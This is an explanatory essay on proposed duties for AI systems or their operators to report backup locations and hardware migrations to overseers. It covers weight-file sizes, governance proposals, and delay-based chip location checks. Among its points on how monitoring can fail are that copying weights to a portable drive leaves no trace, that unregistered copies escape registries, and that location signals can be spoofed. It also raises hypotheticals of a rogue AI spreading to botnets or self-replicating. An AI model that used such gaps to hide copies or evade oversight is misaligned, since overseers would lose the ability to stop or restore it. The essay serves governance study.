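# Requirements for AI Systems to Report Their Location, Backups and Migrations to Overseers

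## How an AI system is stored, copied and moved

An advanced AI system consists of files and the machines that run them. The company in charge can copy the files, store backups in other buildings and move the work between data centres, and people outside the company seldom see this happen. Some writers on AI governance propose that an overseer (a regulator, an auditor, an international agency or a designated person) should know where the latest backup of such a system is stored and be told when the system moves to other hardware. The reports would come from the system itself or from its operator, the company or person who runs it and controls its hardware account. Whether such a rule makes sense depends a good deal on what the files contain, how big they are and how fast a copy can be moved.

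### What the system consists of

A language model's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers. Software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights, and uses the result to produce the next fragment of text. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same until the developer trains the model further. As news.at points out in *Mistral Large 4*, anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own servers instead of through the developer's cloud.

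A model's weights cost far less to copy than to produce. The French company Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, on 3,800 NVIDIA chips, according to Lautier's article *Mistral Large 4*. A compressed copy can run on four chips. An overseer would therefore want to track a file that can run on about a thousandth of the chips used to train it.

An instance is one running copy of a model. To start one, an engineer types a command, and serving software reads the weights from storage into the memory of a group of chips. vLLM is one such piece of software, and its setup guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives a command of a few lines for the predecessor of Large 4. The command divides the model over eight GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work); a more compressed version needs four. No single chip holds the whole model. Loading doesn't change the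 stored file. When the engineer ends the instance, the chips' memory clears, but the file remains, and the same command can start another instance.

A commercial service runs many instances of a model and sends each request to one with spare capacity, so two messages in the same conversation can be processed on different machines. A single instance can also be divided among many chips. In the setup NVIDIA describes for Mistral Large 3, one group of chips can read the prompt and another can write the answer, and the model's component networks are spread across a large group of linked processors. Operators add instances when demand rises and remove them when it falls. Several companies may also run the same model. Mistral sells access to Large 4 through its own interface, and Microsoft was the first cloud company to offer it as well, as Lautier reports.

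A working AI system includes more than its weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of the AI that companies use in-house, counts prompts and retrieval databases (collections of documents that a model can search) as part of the system because they strongly affect what it can do. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, also accumulates notes, files, passwords, access keys and a queue of unfinished jobs as it works. Agent state, meaning everything a running system has accumulated beyond its weights, can be tiny compared with the weights. For example, Large 4 can take in a million tokens at once, which is roughly four megabytes of plain English text.

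A backup is a stored copy of the weights, the agent state or both, from which someone can restart the system. A copy of the weights stays current until the next round of training, perhaps for months, but a copy of the agent state is out of date as soon as the agent does anything more. For an agent that works around the clock, the latest backup may well consist of a weights file that is months old and a memory file from the previous night, stored on different disks in different cities.

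### How large a copy is, and how fast it travels

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because its size is public, which is rarely true of the leading closed models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that anyone has been able to download the weights since 29 October 2026. A reporting duty on a single operator would therefore not cover these copies, and the same problem applies to all openly released models. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters in total, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), but Stanciuc reports that it uses only 52 billion on any one task. This is because the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step of the calculation uses only four of them plus one shared sub-network. The other 95% of the parameters must still be moved with the model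 and held in memory, because different steps use different sub-networks.

The size of the file in bits is the number of parameters, *N*, times the number of bits that store each one, *b*. Dividing by eight gives the size in bytes. The time to send the file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the line, *R*.

$$\text{size} = \frac{N \times b}{8}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{N \times b}{R}$$

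At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for finished models, Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in 28 minutes. Developers also quantize the weights, meaning they round them to fewer bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. At 4 bits, the model would take up about 0.53 terabytes and transfer in about 7 minutes.

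Real files are somewhat larger than this. NVIDIA published measured sizes for its Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. It takes up 1,121 gigabytes at 16 bits and 352.3 gigabytes in the "4-bit" version, whereas storing every parameter at 4 bits would take 275. The file is larger because the engineers leave the layers most sensitive to rounding at 8 or 16 bits. Large 4 follows the same pattern. Spider's Web gives about 610 gigabytes for the official 4-bit file, some 16 per cent above the calculated figure, which adds a minute to the transfer. Volunteers have compressed the model much further than Mistral did.

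| Form of Mistral Large 4 | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter (calculated) | 2.1 TB | 28 minutes |
| Official 8-bit file (Spider's Web) | just over 1 TB | about 14 minutes |
| 4 bits per parameter (calculated) | 0.53 TB | 7 minutes |
| Official 4-bit file (Spider's Web) | about 610 GB | about 8 minutes |
| Volunteers' version at roughly 2 bits (Spider's Web) | about 298 GB | about 4 minutes |
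| Volunteers' version at roughly 1 bit (Lautier) | 233 GB | about 3 minutes |

These times assume that nothing else is using the connection and that the disks at both ends can keep up. On a 1-gigabit connection, each transfer takes ten times as long, so the 16-bit version needs four hours and forty minutes. Any of these files also fits on a portable hard drive, and carrying the drive out of the building leaves no trace on the network.

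Compression also reduces the hardware needed to run the model. Mistral's 4-bit file needs four data-centre GPUs, but Spider's Web reports that staff at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran Large 4 on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The official 4-bit file would not fit in that memory, so they must have used one of the smaller versions. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much the heavier compression reduces quality. Fifteen tokens a second is too slow to serve many customers, but it would be enough for one patient user or one agent with no deadline.

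A migration moves the system, or a copy able to run, to hardware it did not use before. A computer does this by writing a second copy at the destination, and the original remains unless someone deletes it. If no one does, the system has been duplicated, but an observer at the destination cannot tell whether the original was deleted. Migration is quickest when the destination already has the same model installed, because the operator then needs to send only the agent state and not the weights. Four megabytes of agent state cross a 10-gigabit line in a few thousandths of a second.

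### The duty and the argument for it

In its simplest form, the duty requires an AI system to disclose where its latest backup is and to notify an overseer of each change of hardware. It does not specify whether the notice comes before or after the move. Both parts are needed because a list of locations can be out of date within half an hour.

The argument for it runs roughly as follows.

1. An overseer must be able to stop an AI system that has become dangerous, or to restore an earlier version of it.
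2. Stopping a system for good means reaching every running instance and every copy that someone could restart.
3. Nobody can reach what they cannot find.
4. So the overseer needs to know where the instances and the copies are, and needs to hear when that changes.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) set out what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work. They begin with the location of chips, because authorities have to know where the hardware is to inspect it or shut it down. In an appendix on emergencies, the first task is to find out which machines a rogue AI is running on, for instance through its internet address. They think it would be fairly easy to locate the AI and switch it off if it has spread only to a few data centres. If many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines),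 they say the search could be "effectively impossible".

Backups, like chips, must be located before anyone can act on them, but they are harder to count. Chips are physical objects made in a few dozen advanced factories, so a supplier can track shipments. When somebody copies a weights file, the original stays in place, so no missing file reveals the copy.

Each step of the argument is open to challenge. The claim that an overseer should have the power to stop a private company's system is political, and Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly extend governments' authority over AI development. Anyone who rejects that power has little reason to want reports that would help an overseer use it.

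The less hardware an AI system needs, the more important it is for an overseer who wants to stop it to find every copy. A copy stored on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, so an overseer who controlled all the hardware capable of running it could ignore the file. Plans to control AI through chips rest largely on this idea. Controlling the chips may be enough for a model that fills a rack of data-centre GPUs. It is not enough for a model that somebody can compress onto a desktop computer, unless the overseer is prepared to police desktop computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer machines from monitoring, but they drop the exemption if sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

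A duty to report where an AI system is stored probably matters most when an operator reports honestly and later loses control of the system. The operator might go bankrupt, lose its accounts to an intruder, or find that the system no longer responds to commands. An overseer who already has last week's list of locations can start work at once, whereas nobody could compile that list during the emergency. The duty seems useless in two other cases. If a company is willing and able to obey a shutdown order, the regulator doesn't need to know the system's locations. If a company intends to defy the order, it can file false reports.

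Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be used anywhere else. A system used only internally has no outside customers or launch date, so an overseer who relied on public releases would not know it existed. A reporting duty that began only at public release would therefore miss these systems when they were newest and least understood.

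### Stopping and restoring need different information

The first premise joins two aims with an "or", and a report must meet quite different requirements for each. Barnett and colleagues cover only stopping, and none of their emergency measures restores an earlier version.

To stop a system for good, the overseer needs a complete list of its copies. One forgotten copy is enough to bring the system back, and an old version may be nearly as dangerous as the new one. The list has to cover both running instances and stored files, include who controls each machine, and be up to date. Migration notices matter mostly because they keep the list up to date.

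Restoring a system takes only one copy, but it has to be the right one. Suppose an agent manages deliveries for a chain of hospitals, and on Tuesday afternoon someone plants false instructions in its memory. The operator makes a backup every night. Tuesday's backup contains the false instructions, so the overseer needs Monday's. The backups' addresses are of little help in choosing between them, and where the live system was running on Tuesday hardly matters. The overseer has to know the date of each copy, which version of the weights goes with which agent state, and whether anyone has altered the files since. Restoring the copy also requires free hardware to run it and, if it is encrypted, the key.

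The plain form of the duty, which requires reporting the location of the latest backup, fits neither of these two lists well. A duty meant for stopping a system would have to cover every copy, and the latest backup is only one of them. A duty meant for restoring a system after slow corruption would have to cover a dated series of backups, because the latest is the most likely to contain the damage. The plain form is best suited to a crash or a fire, where the system was healthy until the end and someone wants it running again with as little lost as possible.

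The two aims can also conflict. If an overseer deletes every copy, there is nothing left to restore, and the hospitals have to manage without their agent. An overseer who keeps a copy in reserve has to guard it, because anyone who steals it can start the system again.

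## Who has proposed such reporting, and what each version asks

Few named writers, and perhaps none, advocate requiring an AI system to report where its latest backup is stored and to notify overseers every time it changes hardware. Those who propose something similar usually want only one part of this. Some leave the copies to the operator's staff. Others would tie the AI to a registered machine, or build the reporting into its software and chips. The proposals vary widely in how much an overseer would learn, and under a couple of them the overseer would learn nothing.

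### Leaving the copies to people

One of the earliest versions was written before any such system existed. In *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, Sudia (2004) described how American law could accommodate artilects, a word he credits to Hugo de Garis and uses for artificial minds far more capable than human ones. The proposal reflects his background as a lawyer who had helped banks set standards for digital signatures. Each artilect would have its own company, which would own the code and the database. Human officers would approve the plans, the budget and any unusual contract. The staff would make a backup every night and keep a log of each day's events. After a crash, they would load the last backup and replay the log to bring the artilect's knowledge up to date.

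The log is a useful addition. In the earlier example of the hospitals' delivery agent, someone planted false instructions on Tuesday afternoon. If the staff restored only Monday night's backup, they would lose everything the agent did on Tuesday morning. With a log, they could then replay the morning and stop just before the tampering. To do this, an overseer would need to know where both the backup and the log are.

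The scheme doesn't require the company to tell outsiders where its backups are. Sudia suggests that the managers may have a duty to keep the artilect's stored state current, but this is to preserve its value, so they would presumably owe that duty to the investors. Regulators become involved later, when there are too many artilects for human staff to supervise individually. If someone makes a serious allegation against an artilect, regulators could revoke its digital identity, freeze its assets, cut off its network access or power it down. To power it down, they would need to know which machines it runs on, and they could ask the company's employees while it still has any. But Sudia also expects legislatures to let a competent artilect become the sole officer and director of its own company, because by then the human staff will have little left to do. Regulators would then have to ask the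 artilect itself, since the staff who ran the nightly backup would be gone.

Juan Del Ser, a researcher at the Spanish institute Tecnalia, would have such reports go through the AI system's owner. His views appear in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. The network drew up 22 questions about governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can learn, edit its own code and deal with unfamiliar problems at least about as well as people do. It gathered the views of 55 experts and public figures. Some gave interviews or wrote answers, and the network collected the others' views from statements they had made elsewhere. None of the 55 mentions backups or asks for notice when a system changes hardware.

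Del Ser proposes monitoring channels for AGI systems and wants the supervisory agency to know what to measure and how to contact the owner if a system misbehaves. These powers would apply in every country where people use the system, wherever the owner is. In effect, the agency would get the owner's contact details instead of the system's location, and those details would be of little help once the owner had lost control of the system.

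An owner can also go out of business, and *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* contains a rule for that. It proposes that developers archive AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals, in a store that cannot send large amounts of data over the network. If a firm closes, the surviving firms must take over responsibility for its archive. The policy is meant to improve relations with later AI systems. The post gives this a fairly small chance of working, but recommends the policy because it costs almost nothing. Under this rule, someone is always responsible for the archive. However, the surviving firms would need to know that the archive exists, so some sort of list would have to remain after the firm closes.

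### One registered machine

The science-fiction writer David Brin came closer to proposing a location requirement in a 2023 WIRED essay. He wanted every higher-level AI that seeks people's trust to keep a registered core in one specific piece of hardware. Others would refuse to do business with unregistered systems.

Because hardware stays in place, a register of cores would also record their locations. If a core moved to another machine, someone would have to correct its entry, which amounts to a migration notice for the core. The rest of the system could presumably run anywhere. An AI or operator that can manage without other people's trust has no reason to register, and a second copy on an unregistered disk would be excluded from honest business but would run just as well. Brin's version would therefore help an overseer identify whom a customer is dealing with more than it would help find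 every copy.

Sudia reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by assuming that an artilect's code and data would stay together, under common control from a central location. He had three reasons. Two copies begin to diverge as soon as they run because they have different experiences, so anyone who wants one continuous personality should keep it in one place. Hardware was getting cheaper, so there was little need to spread a single artilect over several sites. And data would probably keep moving much faster inside a computer installation than over public lines.

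Two decades later, the assumption holds for the chips that run one instance of a large model, which sit close together because they have to exchange data quickly. It doesn't hold for a service that runs many instances, or for one that stores its weights and agent state in different cities. The agent state, which is closest to what Sudia calls the persona, would easily fit on one machine and is also the easiest part to copy.

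He saw that the assumption might fail. If people began to split artilects or spread them around the world, he wrote, the law would need to establish where such an entity is "deemed to be located", and someone would have to decide which instance may use the registered and insured identity. He didn't find this alarming, since multinational companies already raise the same problem. He expected makers to propose technical standards one day, including a definition of an artilect's location and "boundaries" for legal and political purposes, but in 2004 he thought formal work on that definition was premature. Any reporting rule needs such a definition so that operators know what counts as a location.

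Registration puts the registered party at risk. Sudia describes what a crooked hosting company could do to an artilect on its machines: cut the power, extract the passwords, sign documents in its name, sell its property and empty its bank account. A public list of registered cores would help anyone who wanted to steal or sabotage a system. That is a reason to give the addresses to an overseer in confidence, although the overseer's list would still be a target for theft.

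### Reports from inside the machine

Karl Schroeder, another science-fiction author in the 2023 study, sees no credible way to control AI through software and proposes that legislators control the hardware instead. Every AI machine in the participating countries would contain a chip whose code nobody can alter. The chip would read the memory in which the AI is "thinking" and require a description of those thoughts in ordinary language, perhaps once a second. It would then check whether the described action reduces suffering, increases prosperity and is based on a proper understanding of the consequences.

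Schroeder asks for a very demanding report, which goes to a chip. A report of which program is running on which machine would be much easier to produce and check, because nobody would have to interpret a mind. A duty to report only location would require less of the chip than Schroeder's proposal does, though whether anyone can build a chip that the operator cannot get round is a separate problem.

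In the same study, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that governments will eventually have to regulate hardware so that it runs only code that is certifiably safe, to prevent the accidental or malicious release of an uncontrollable system. If all suitable hardware worked this way, copies of an uncertified AI would not run anywhere, so the overseer wouldn't need reports of where they went. A certified AI could still move unnoticed, so the scheme does little to help an overseer restore a system or stop one that was certified by mistake.

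Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, says that an AI which keeps changing needs continuous auditing, and that his company TrueAGI is working on it. He considers this a technical problem, but not an incredibly hard one. Elsewhere in the Millennium Project's study, he says that controlling AGI worldwide would take enforcement in the style of Orwell's *1984*, because a given level of intelligence will require fewer and fewer computers. The two views are compatible if developers choose whether to run the audit, but hard to reconcile if a government requires it of everyone, as it would with a reporting duty.

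Francesca Rossi of IBM raises a narrower objection. She would audit the systems that people use but not research and development, because research may show how to fix the problems. An auditor who followed her advice would not learn about models still in training or the backups their developers make along the way. The models left out include the in-house systems that Stix and colleagues worry about. Rossi's concern about slowing research seems weaker against a reporting rule than against a ban, because an engineer who has to record where a file went can still do the experiment.

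### How a panel rated the pieces

The Millennium Project then put its ideas to a much larger group in a real-time Delphi study. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer questions, see one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Instead of rounds, the real-time version let participants return to a website as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023 to read the comments and change their own. The Millennium Project published the results as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

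According to its introduction, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, 229 gave at least one answer and 113 gave none. The last two figures add up to 342, but the discrepancy is too small to affect anything. The way the network found its panel may well matter, because its national branches and other contacts recruited the people they could reach. About 39 per cent of the panel came from Europe and 3 per cent from Africa, and the list of participants includes the Millennium Project's own chief executive. The percentages in the results are therefore not a reliable measure of opinion among AI researchers in general.

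Panel members scored 41 possible requirements, and for each one the published results give the share of scores that were 9 or 10. None of the 41 concerns backups, the location of a system or a change of hardware. These come nearest:

| Requirement | Share scoring it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot turn off the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
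| Built-in audit software pauses the AGI when it does something unexpected | 55% |
| Authorised third parties make unscheduled inspections and tests | 47% |
| Humans supervise recursive self-improvement and self-replication | 41% |
| An independent international body continually monitors compliance | 38% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software, updated like an anti-virus program | 33% |
| Users keep a log of the AGI's use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
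| Embedded software connects every AGI to national governance systems for continuous audit | 29% |

The panel supported the power to stop an AGI far more strongly than the monitoring that would show where to use it. An off-switch for a single machine works without a register, but if there are copies in several cities, a switch that reaches only the known copies may not achieve much. We don't know how the panel would have scored a register of copies if the question had explained this.

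Both requirements put audit software inside the AGI, but in the one with 55 per cent support the software acts when something goes wrong, while in the one with 29 per cent it stays connected to governments all the time. Perhaps people disliked the permanent connection. If so, occasional notices about backups and moves might get more support than continuous audit. However, the two requirements came up under different questions, and other differences in wording could explain the gap.

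The more popular wording of the built-in audit requirement may have come from ChatGPT. In the 2023 study, the team printed ChatGPT's answers among those of the experts. One of ChatGPT's answers describes a continuous audit system that pauses an AGI when it does something unexpected and then determines "why and how the AGI failed or caused harm". The requirement that the panel later scored uses almost the same words. However, the team may have put the idea into its question to ChatGPT, so the similarity doesn't show where the idea came from.

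The share of 9s and 10s also leaves out most of what the panel thought. Continuous audit got a 9 or 10 from 29 per cent of respondents, but the other 71 per cent did not necessarily oppose it, because the share excludes a 7 just as it excludes a 1. One respondent liked the idea of governance software but gave it a 7 because they thought it unrealistic. Another gave early warnings of superintelligence a 10 mainly because a high score would make the necessary discussions more likely. The Millennium Project does not publish the average score for each requirement or the number of people who scored it.

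The 41 per cent for supervised self-improvement and self-replication is hard to use for a different reason. It combines self-improvement, which changes what a system can do, with self-replication, which produces another copy. Only self-replication has much to do with backups and migration. A respondent suggested separating the two. The executive summary does, recommending human supervision for replication and guidelines for improvement, although nobody had voted on them separately. Even the replication half leaves out the ordinary case, in which an engineer moves the system and the AI takes no part in the decision.

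The executive summary also lists continuous audit through embedded software as a recommendation for developers, but omits its share of top scores. Only one of the 41 requirements had a smaller share. The summary includes the UN governance software in a weaker form, recommending that the UN "consider" developing it, and only for certified AGIs. Read alone, the summary makes the panel's support for these ideas look stronger than it was.

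### Permission for extra hardware

The closest thing to a migration rule in either study is a comment by one panel member, who feared an AGI that spreads like a virus, gains access to machines without authorisation and multiplies. To prevent this, the respondent said, the AGI should stay in a controlled environment where it cannot change its own code. Any extra computing, storage, hardware or network access should need explicit human approval, for a specific purpose and subject to audit.

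This goes further than a notice, because the human hears about the move beforehand and can refuse. It also covers storage, so an AGI that wanted to put a backup on a new disk would have to ask. But if an operator shuts down eight chips in Dublin and starts the same system on eight in Oslo, the system has changed country without gaining hardware, so arguably nobody needs to approve the move. The comment also doesn't say who the human is. If one of the operator's engineers can approve the request, an outside overseer may never hear of it.

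If the human is a regulator, there would be too many new instances to consider each one in time. For the rule to work, the regulator would probably have to approve a range in advance, for instance up to a thousand chips in three named data centres, and require a new request only for anything outside it. The regulator would then know where the system could be running but not where it was at a given moment, which may be enough for planning a shutdown.

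The panel also considered a plan that would make most reports unnecessary. All the most powerful AI chips would go into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, and a treaty would give every member country the same right of access. Inspectors in the centres could see what was running, and a backup stored elsewhere would be useless to anyone without access to a centre. Of the 180 people who rated the plan, 75 expected its effectiveness to be high or very high and 64 expected it to be low or very low.

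That last advantage depends on how much hardware an AI needs. One sceptic objected that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can already develop and deploy AI systems, so the plan would fail unless governments also restricted ordinary computers. This objection is wrong about training the largest models but much stronger about running a finished one, as the desktop copy of Mistral Large 4 showed.

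### What the sceptics said

Many of the comments the Millennium Project collected oppose monitoring of any kind, and some of the objections would apply more strongly to a reporting requirement than others.

The most common complaint is that dishonest operators will ignore the rules. One respondent wanted embedded governance software to be voluntary because it does little or nothing to limit people who bypass laws and treaties. Another went further and argued that compulsory registration leads to secret systems. This respondent would give developers who agree to monitoring early access to the most advanced chips and research, before better algorithms reduce the need for such chips. As in Brin's scheme, operators would gain something by registering, but access to chips is a more tangible reward than trust. The offer will no longer attract developers once they can manage with ordinary hardware,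 which is also when copies become hardest to find.

A respondent who supported safety standards but gave continuous audits only average scores raised more practical questions about who would carry out the audits, which organisation is truly impartial, and who would receive all the data. Required location reports would produce far less data than a continuous audit, perhaps a few lines for each backup, but the overseer's impartiality would matter just as much. An overseer with an up-to-date list of copies could use it to shut down a dangerous system, or to disable a rival country's systems at the start of a war.

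An anonymous OECD retiree who contributed to the Millennium Project's earlier study strongly supports global control, but thinks the greatest risk of governing AGI is that somebody takes over the governing body and uses it for other purposes. That risk is a reason to give the overseer a narrow mandate. It is also a reason to split up the list, so that national authorities hold the addresses and an international agency sees them only in an emergency, though this would slow the agency's response.

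One respondent argued that audit software makes no sense because nobody can judge from outside what an idea means inside a mind, and that an auditor can evaluate only actions. That objection applies to Schroeder's chip but not to a report that a certain file is on a certain disk, because an inspector can visit the disk and check the file's fingerprint. Another commenter observes that international control has a poor record even for landmines, chemical weapons and other things that inspectors can physically examine, and expects AGI to be harder. This seems right for weights files, because confirming that one copy is present does not show whether there is another elsewhere.

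The philosopher Boris Grozdanoff, who put a 90 per cent chance on a singularity within six years, wrote the only comment that uses the word "migrate". He thought that humans could regain control only by destroying the electronics, and that a superintelligence might avoid even this by moving into human brains, which no version of the reporting duty covers.

### Who would have to file the report

| Version | Who acts | What an overseer learns | What stands behind it |
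|---|---|---|---|
| Sudia | The company's staff make the backups | Nothing, unless it asks | Regulators can suspend the artilect or cut its power |
| Brin | The AI that wants trust registers a core | Which machine holds the core | Others refuse to do business with it |
| Del Ser | The owner | How to monitor the system and reach the owner | The owner is accountable |
| Schroeder | A chip in every AI machine | Not specified: the chip does the checking | The AI cannot ignore or alter the chip |
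| Russell | The hardware checks the code | Nothing about moves | Uncertified code does not run |
| Panel comment on extra hardware | A human approves each request | Each addition in advance, if the overseer is the approver | The AGI does not get the hardware |

Most of these versions leave unclear who would be breaking the law if a report were missing or false. A chip cannot pay a fine, and an AI that registers itself could pay one only if the law treated it as someone who can own and lose property, as Sudia proposes. Otherwise a person or company has to answer for the report, and the law needs a way to connect them to a particular system.

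Two legal proposals from 2026 deal with that connection. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes thin identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human or company that can answer for them, from thick identity, which picks out the AI itself as a distinct unit that persists over time. Thin identity is enough for much of a reporting duty. If a company runs forty instances and keeps six backups, it must report all of them, and nobody has to decide whether they are one AI or forty-six. The company remains responsible for reporting an instance that it moves to another country.

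Thick identity is necessary when the AI itself has the duty to report. Suppose an agent with its own registration copies itself, and the two copies work for different customers for a month, ending up with different memories and perhaps different passwords. If they still count as one AI, one of them could file for both, provided it knows where the other is. If they count as two, the new one needs its own registration, and until it has one, nobody has to report on it. Sudia raises the same problem in a commercial setting by asking which instance may use the insured identity.

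Mingdong He proposes basing a system's identity on its registry entry. The law would start from that entry and the party responsible for it, and the system's files and machines could change without changing its identity. This is close to the reverse of Brin's scheme, which ties identity to a particular machine, so that a migration puts the identity in doubt. Under Mingdong He's approach, a migration is an amendment to the entry, like a company's change of address, and the responsible party has to submit it.

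A registry entry suits AI systems better than a registered machine does, because operators start and stop instances all day. But the registry misses copies that nobody has entered. A thief who takes the weights will not register them, and the original operator is unlikely to be able to report where they have gone. Operators may not know exactly where their own copies are either. A company that rents computing from a cloud provider may know only the region in which its model is running, while the provider's staff know the building and the rack. A reporting rule would need to give the company a right to that information or require the provider to file part of the report.

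## What counts as a system's location, and how it can be checked

An operator reporting its AI system's location has to know which of three locations the overseer means. The storage location is where the disks that hold copies of the weights and agent state are. The compute location is where the machines that have loaded the weights and are answering requests are. The legal seat is where the law treats the system as based, which for now is usually the country where the operator has its registered office.

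A system's operator, chips and backups can be in three different countries. A company with its registered office in Singapore could rent chips in Norway and send its nightly backups to Canada. A regulator who wanted to fine the company would start in Singapore. Someone who wanted to switch the system off would have to reach the Norwegian data centre, and staff restoring it after a fire there would need the Canadian disks. A report that named only one of these places would be true but of little use for the other two tasks.

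This problem has already come up in US export law. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese AI companies rent computing power in data centres abroad instead of buying Nvidia chips. The chips stay in Malaysia or Singapore, where their owners may legally keep them, while the company using them is based in China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries that Chinese firms had used in this way. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the new rules require a licence to send such chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. The department now has to consider where the customer is based as well as where the chip is.

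A legal seat is also the easiest of the three to change on paper. The company in Singapore could move its registered office without moving any files, or move all its machines without moving the office. Sudia left this question to the law. Technical checks can help only with the other two, because no instrument can measure a legal seat.

### Systems without a single address

Suppose an operator runs the first half of a model's calculation in Lyon and the second half in Geneva. Each new fragment of text then requires a round trip between the cities, which takes about a millisecond through optical fibre and makes the system slower but still workable. The system is running in France and Switzerland at once, and an overseer in either country can stop it because neither half can produce an answer alone. Restoring it requires both halves or a complete backup from elsewhere. A rule requiring only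 the system's main location would leave one site unreported. A better rule would require the operator to list every site and say which part of the model is there.

The list has to include the parts because a different arrangement would produce the same two addresses. If Lyon and Geneva each had a complete copy and each served some of the customers, there would be two instances. Cutting the power in Lyon would stop one of them, and the other could take over its work.

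Companies that rent computing often know less than the provider about where their model is running, especially when the cloud service chooses the machine. The service's software assigns whichever machines are free, so an accurate report of the model's location may be out of date within minutes. The customer can still report which data centres its contract allows, but if these are in several countries, it can't be sure which country the model is running in. In an emergency, the overseer would have to ask the provider for a log of which machine ran the model at each moment.

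Some customers have their own reasons to want to know where a system runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that verifying a chip's location could help cloud users confirm that a provider follows local law when processing their data. A hospital that already insists on keeping patient data in one country would lose little if it also had to tell an overseer which country.

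The hardest case is an agent whose memory and model belong to different firms. Suppose a small company in Berlin stores an agent's notes, passwords and unfinished tasks, and sends each request to a model that a larger company runs in Oregon. The larger company serves thousands of other customers on the same machines and may be unable to tell which requests come from this agent. Each company could file an accurate report about its own machines, and an overseer reading either one would not learn that the agent exists.

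Which location matters depends on what the overseer fears. If the agent has gone wrong because someone planted false instructions in its memory, the overseer should act on the disks in Berlin. Shutting down the model in Oregon would stop the agent only until the Berlin company connected the same memory to a different model, and it would cut off the model's other users in the meantime. If the model itself is dangerous, deleting one agent's memory achieves almost nothing. The simplest rule is probably to require each firm to report what it holds, and the firm that holds the memory to name the firm that supplies the model, so that an overseer can put the two reports together.

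### How precise the report has to be

| What the overseer wants to do | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| Decide which country's law applies | Country |
| Stop the system by cutting power to a whole site | Building |
| Stop it without cutting off a site's other customers | Machine |
| Send an inspector | Building, then the machines' serial numbers |
| Restore the system from a backup | The storage account and the exact file |
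| Notice a migration | As fine as the smallest move the rule covers |

Reporting the country is enough for the first of these but for little else. If a company moved its model to different hardware in a data centre across the street, a report that gives only the country would not show the change. Reporting the building may be enough in an emergency, if the overseer is prepared to cut off every other customer there. The building hardly matters for a restoration, because a large data centre contains thousands of disks and staff can usually copy the right file over the network without going there.

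More precise reports are also more dangerous if they leak. To reduce this risk, an overseer could hold only the list of buildings and have the operator produce the machine numbers on demand. This would work for routine inspections, but not once the operator had gone bankrupt or lost control of its accounts.

Ways of checking a location vary just as widely in precision. A satellite receiver of the kind found in phones can be accurate to about three metres. But *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advises against relying on one because researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes the signal. Data centres also tend to block satellite signals. Methods based on nearby phone masts or internet addresses are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres under good conditions, but IAPS considers them insecure too. IAPS prefers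 to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, which is harder to fake but places the chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km.

How much security an overseer needs depends on who is reporting. IAPS thinks the cheap, insecure methods will probably be enough for companies that have little to gain by cheating and a lot to lose if caught, such as US technology companies. An AI developer required to report in its home country would often fall into this group, but a smuggler or a hostile state would not.

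### Measuring distance with a clock

A delay-based check relies on a secret key inside the chip, a number that the chip can use to sign messages without revealing it. It works like this:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
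4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip's key produced it. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the distance *d* is at most the signal speed *v* times the round-trip time *t*, divided by two:

$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km a second, and no signal can travel faster, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km if no faster connection is available.

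A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network or a deliberate delay by the owner could also cause it. Internet traffic can take indirect routes too. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

IAPS gives the example of a server in Osaka and a chip that a Japanese company has bought. If the chip is in Tokyo, the round trip takes about 9.3 milliseconds, so at fibre speed the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, Japan or several other countries, and the authorities would have reason to investigate.

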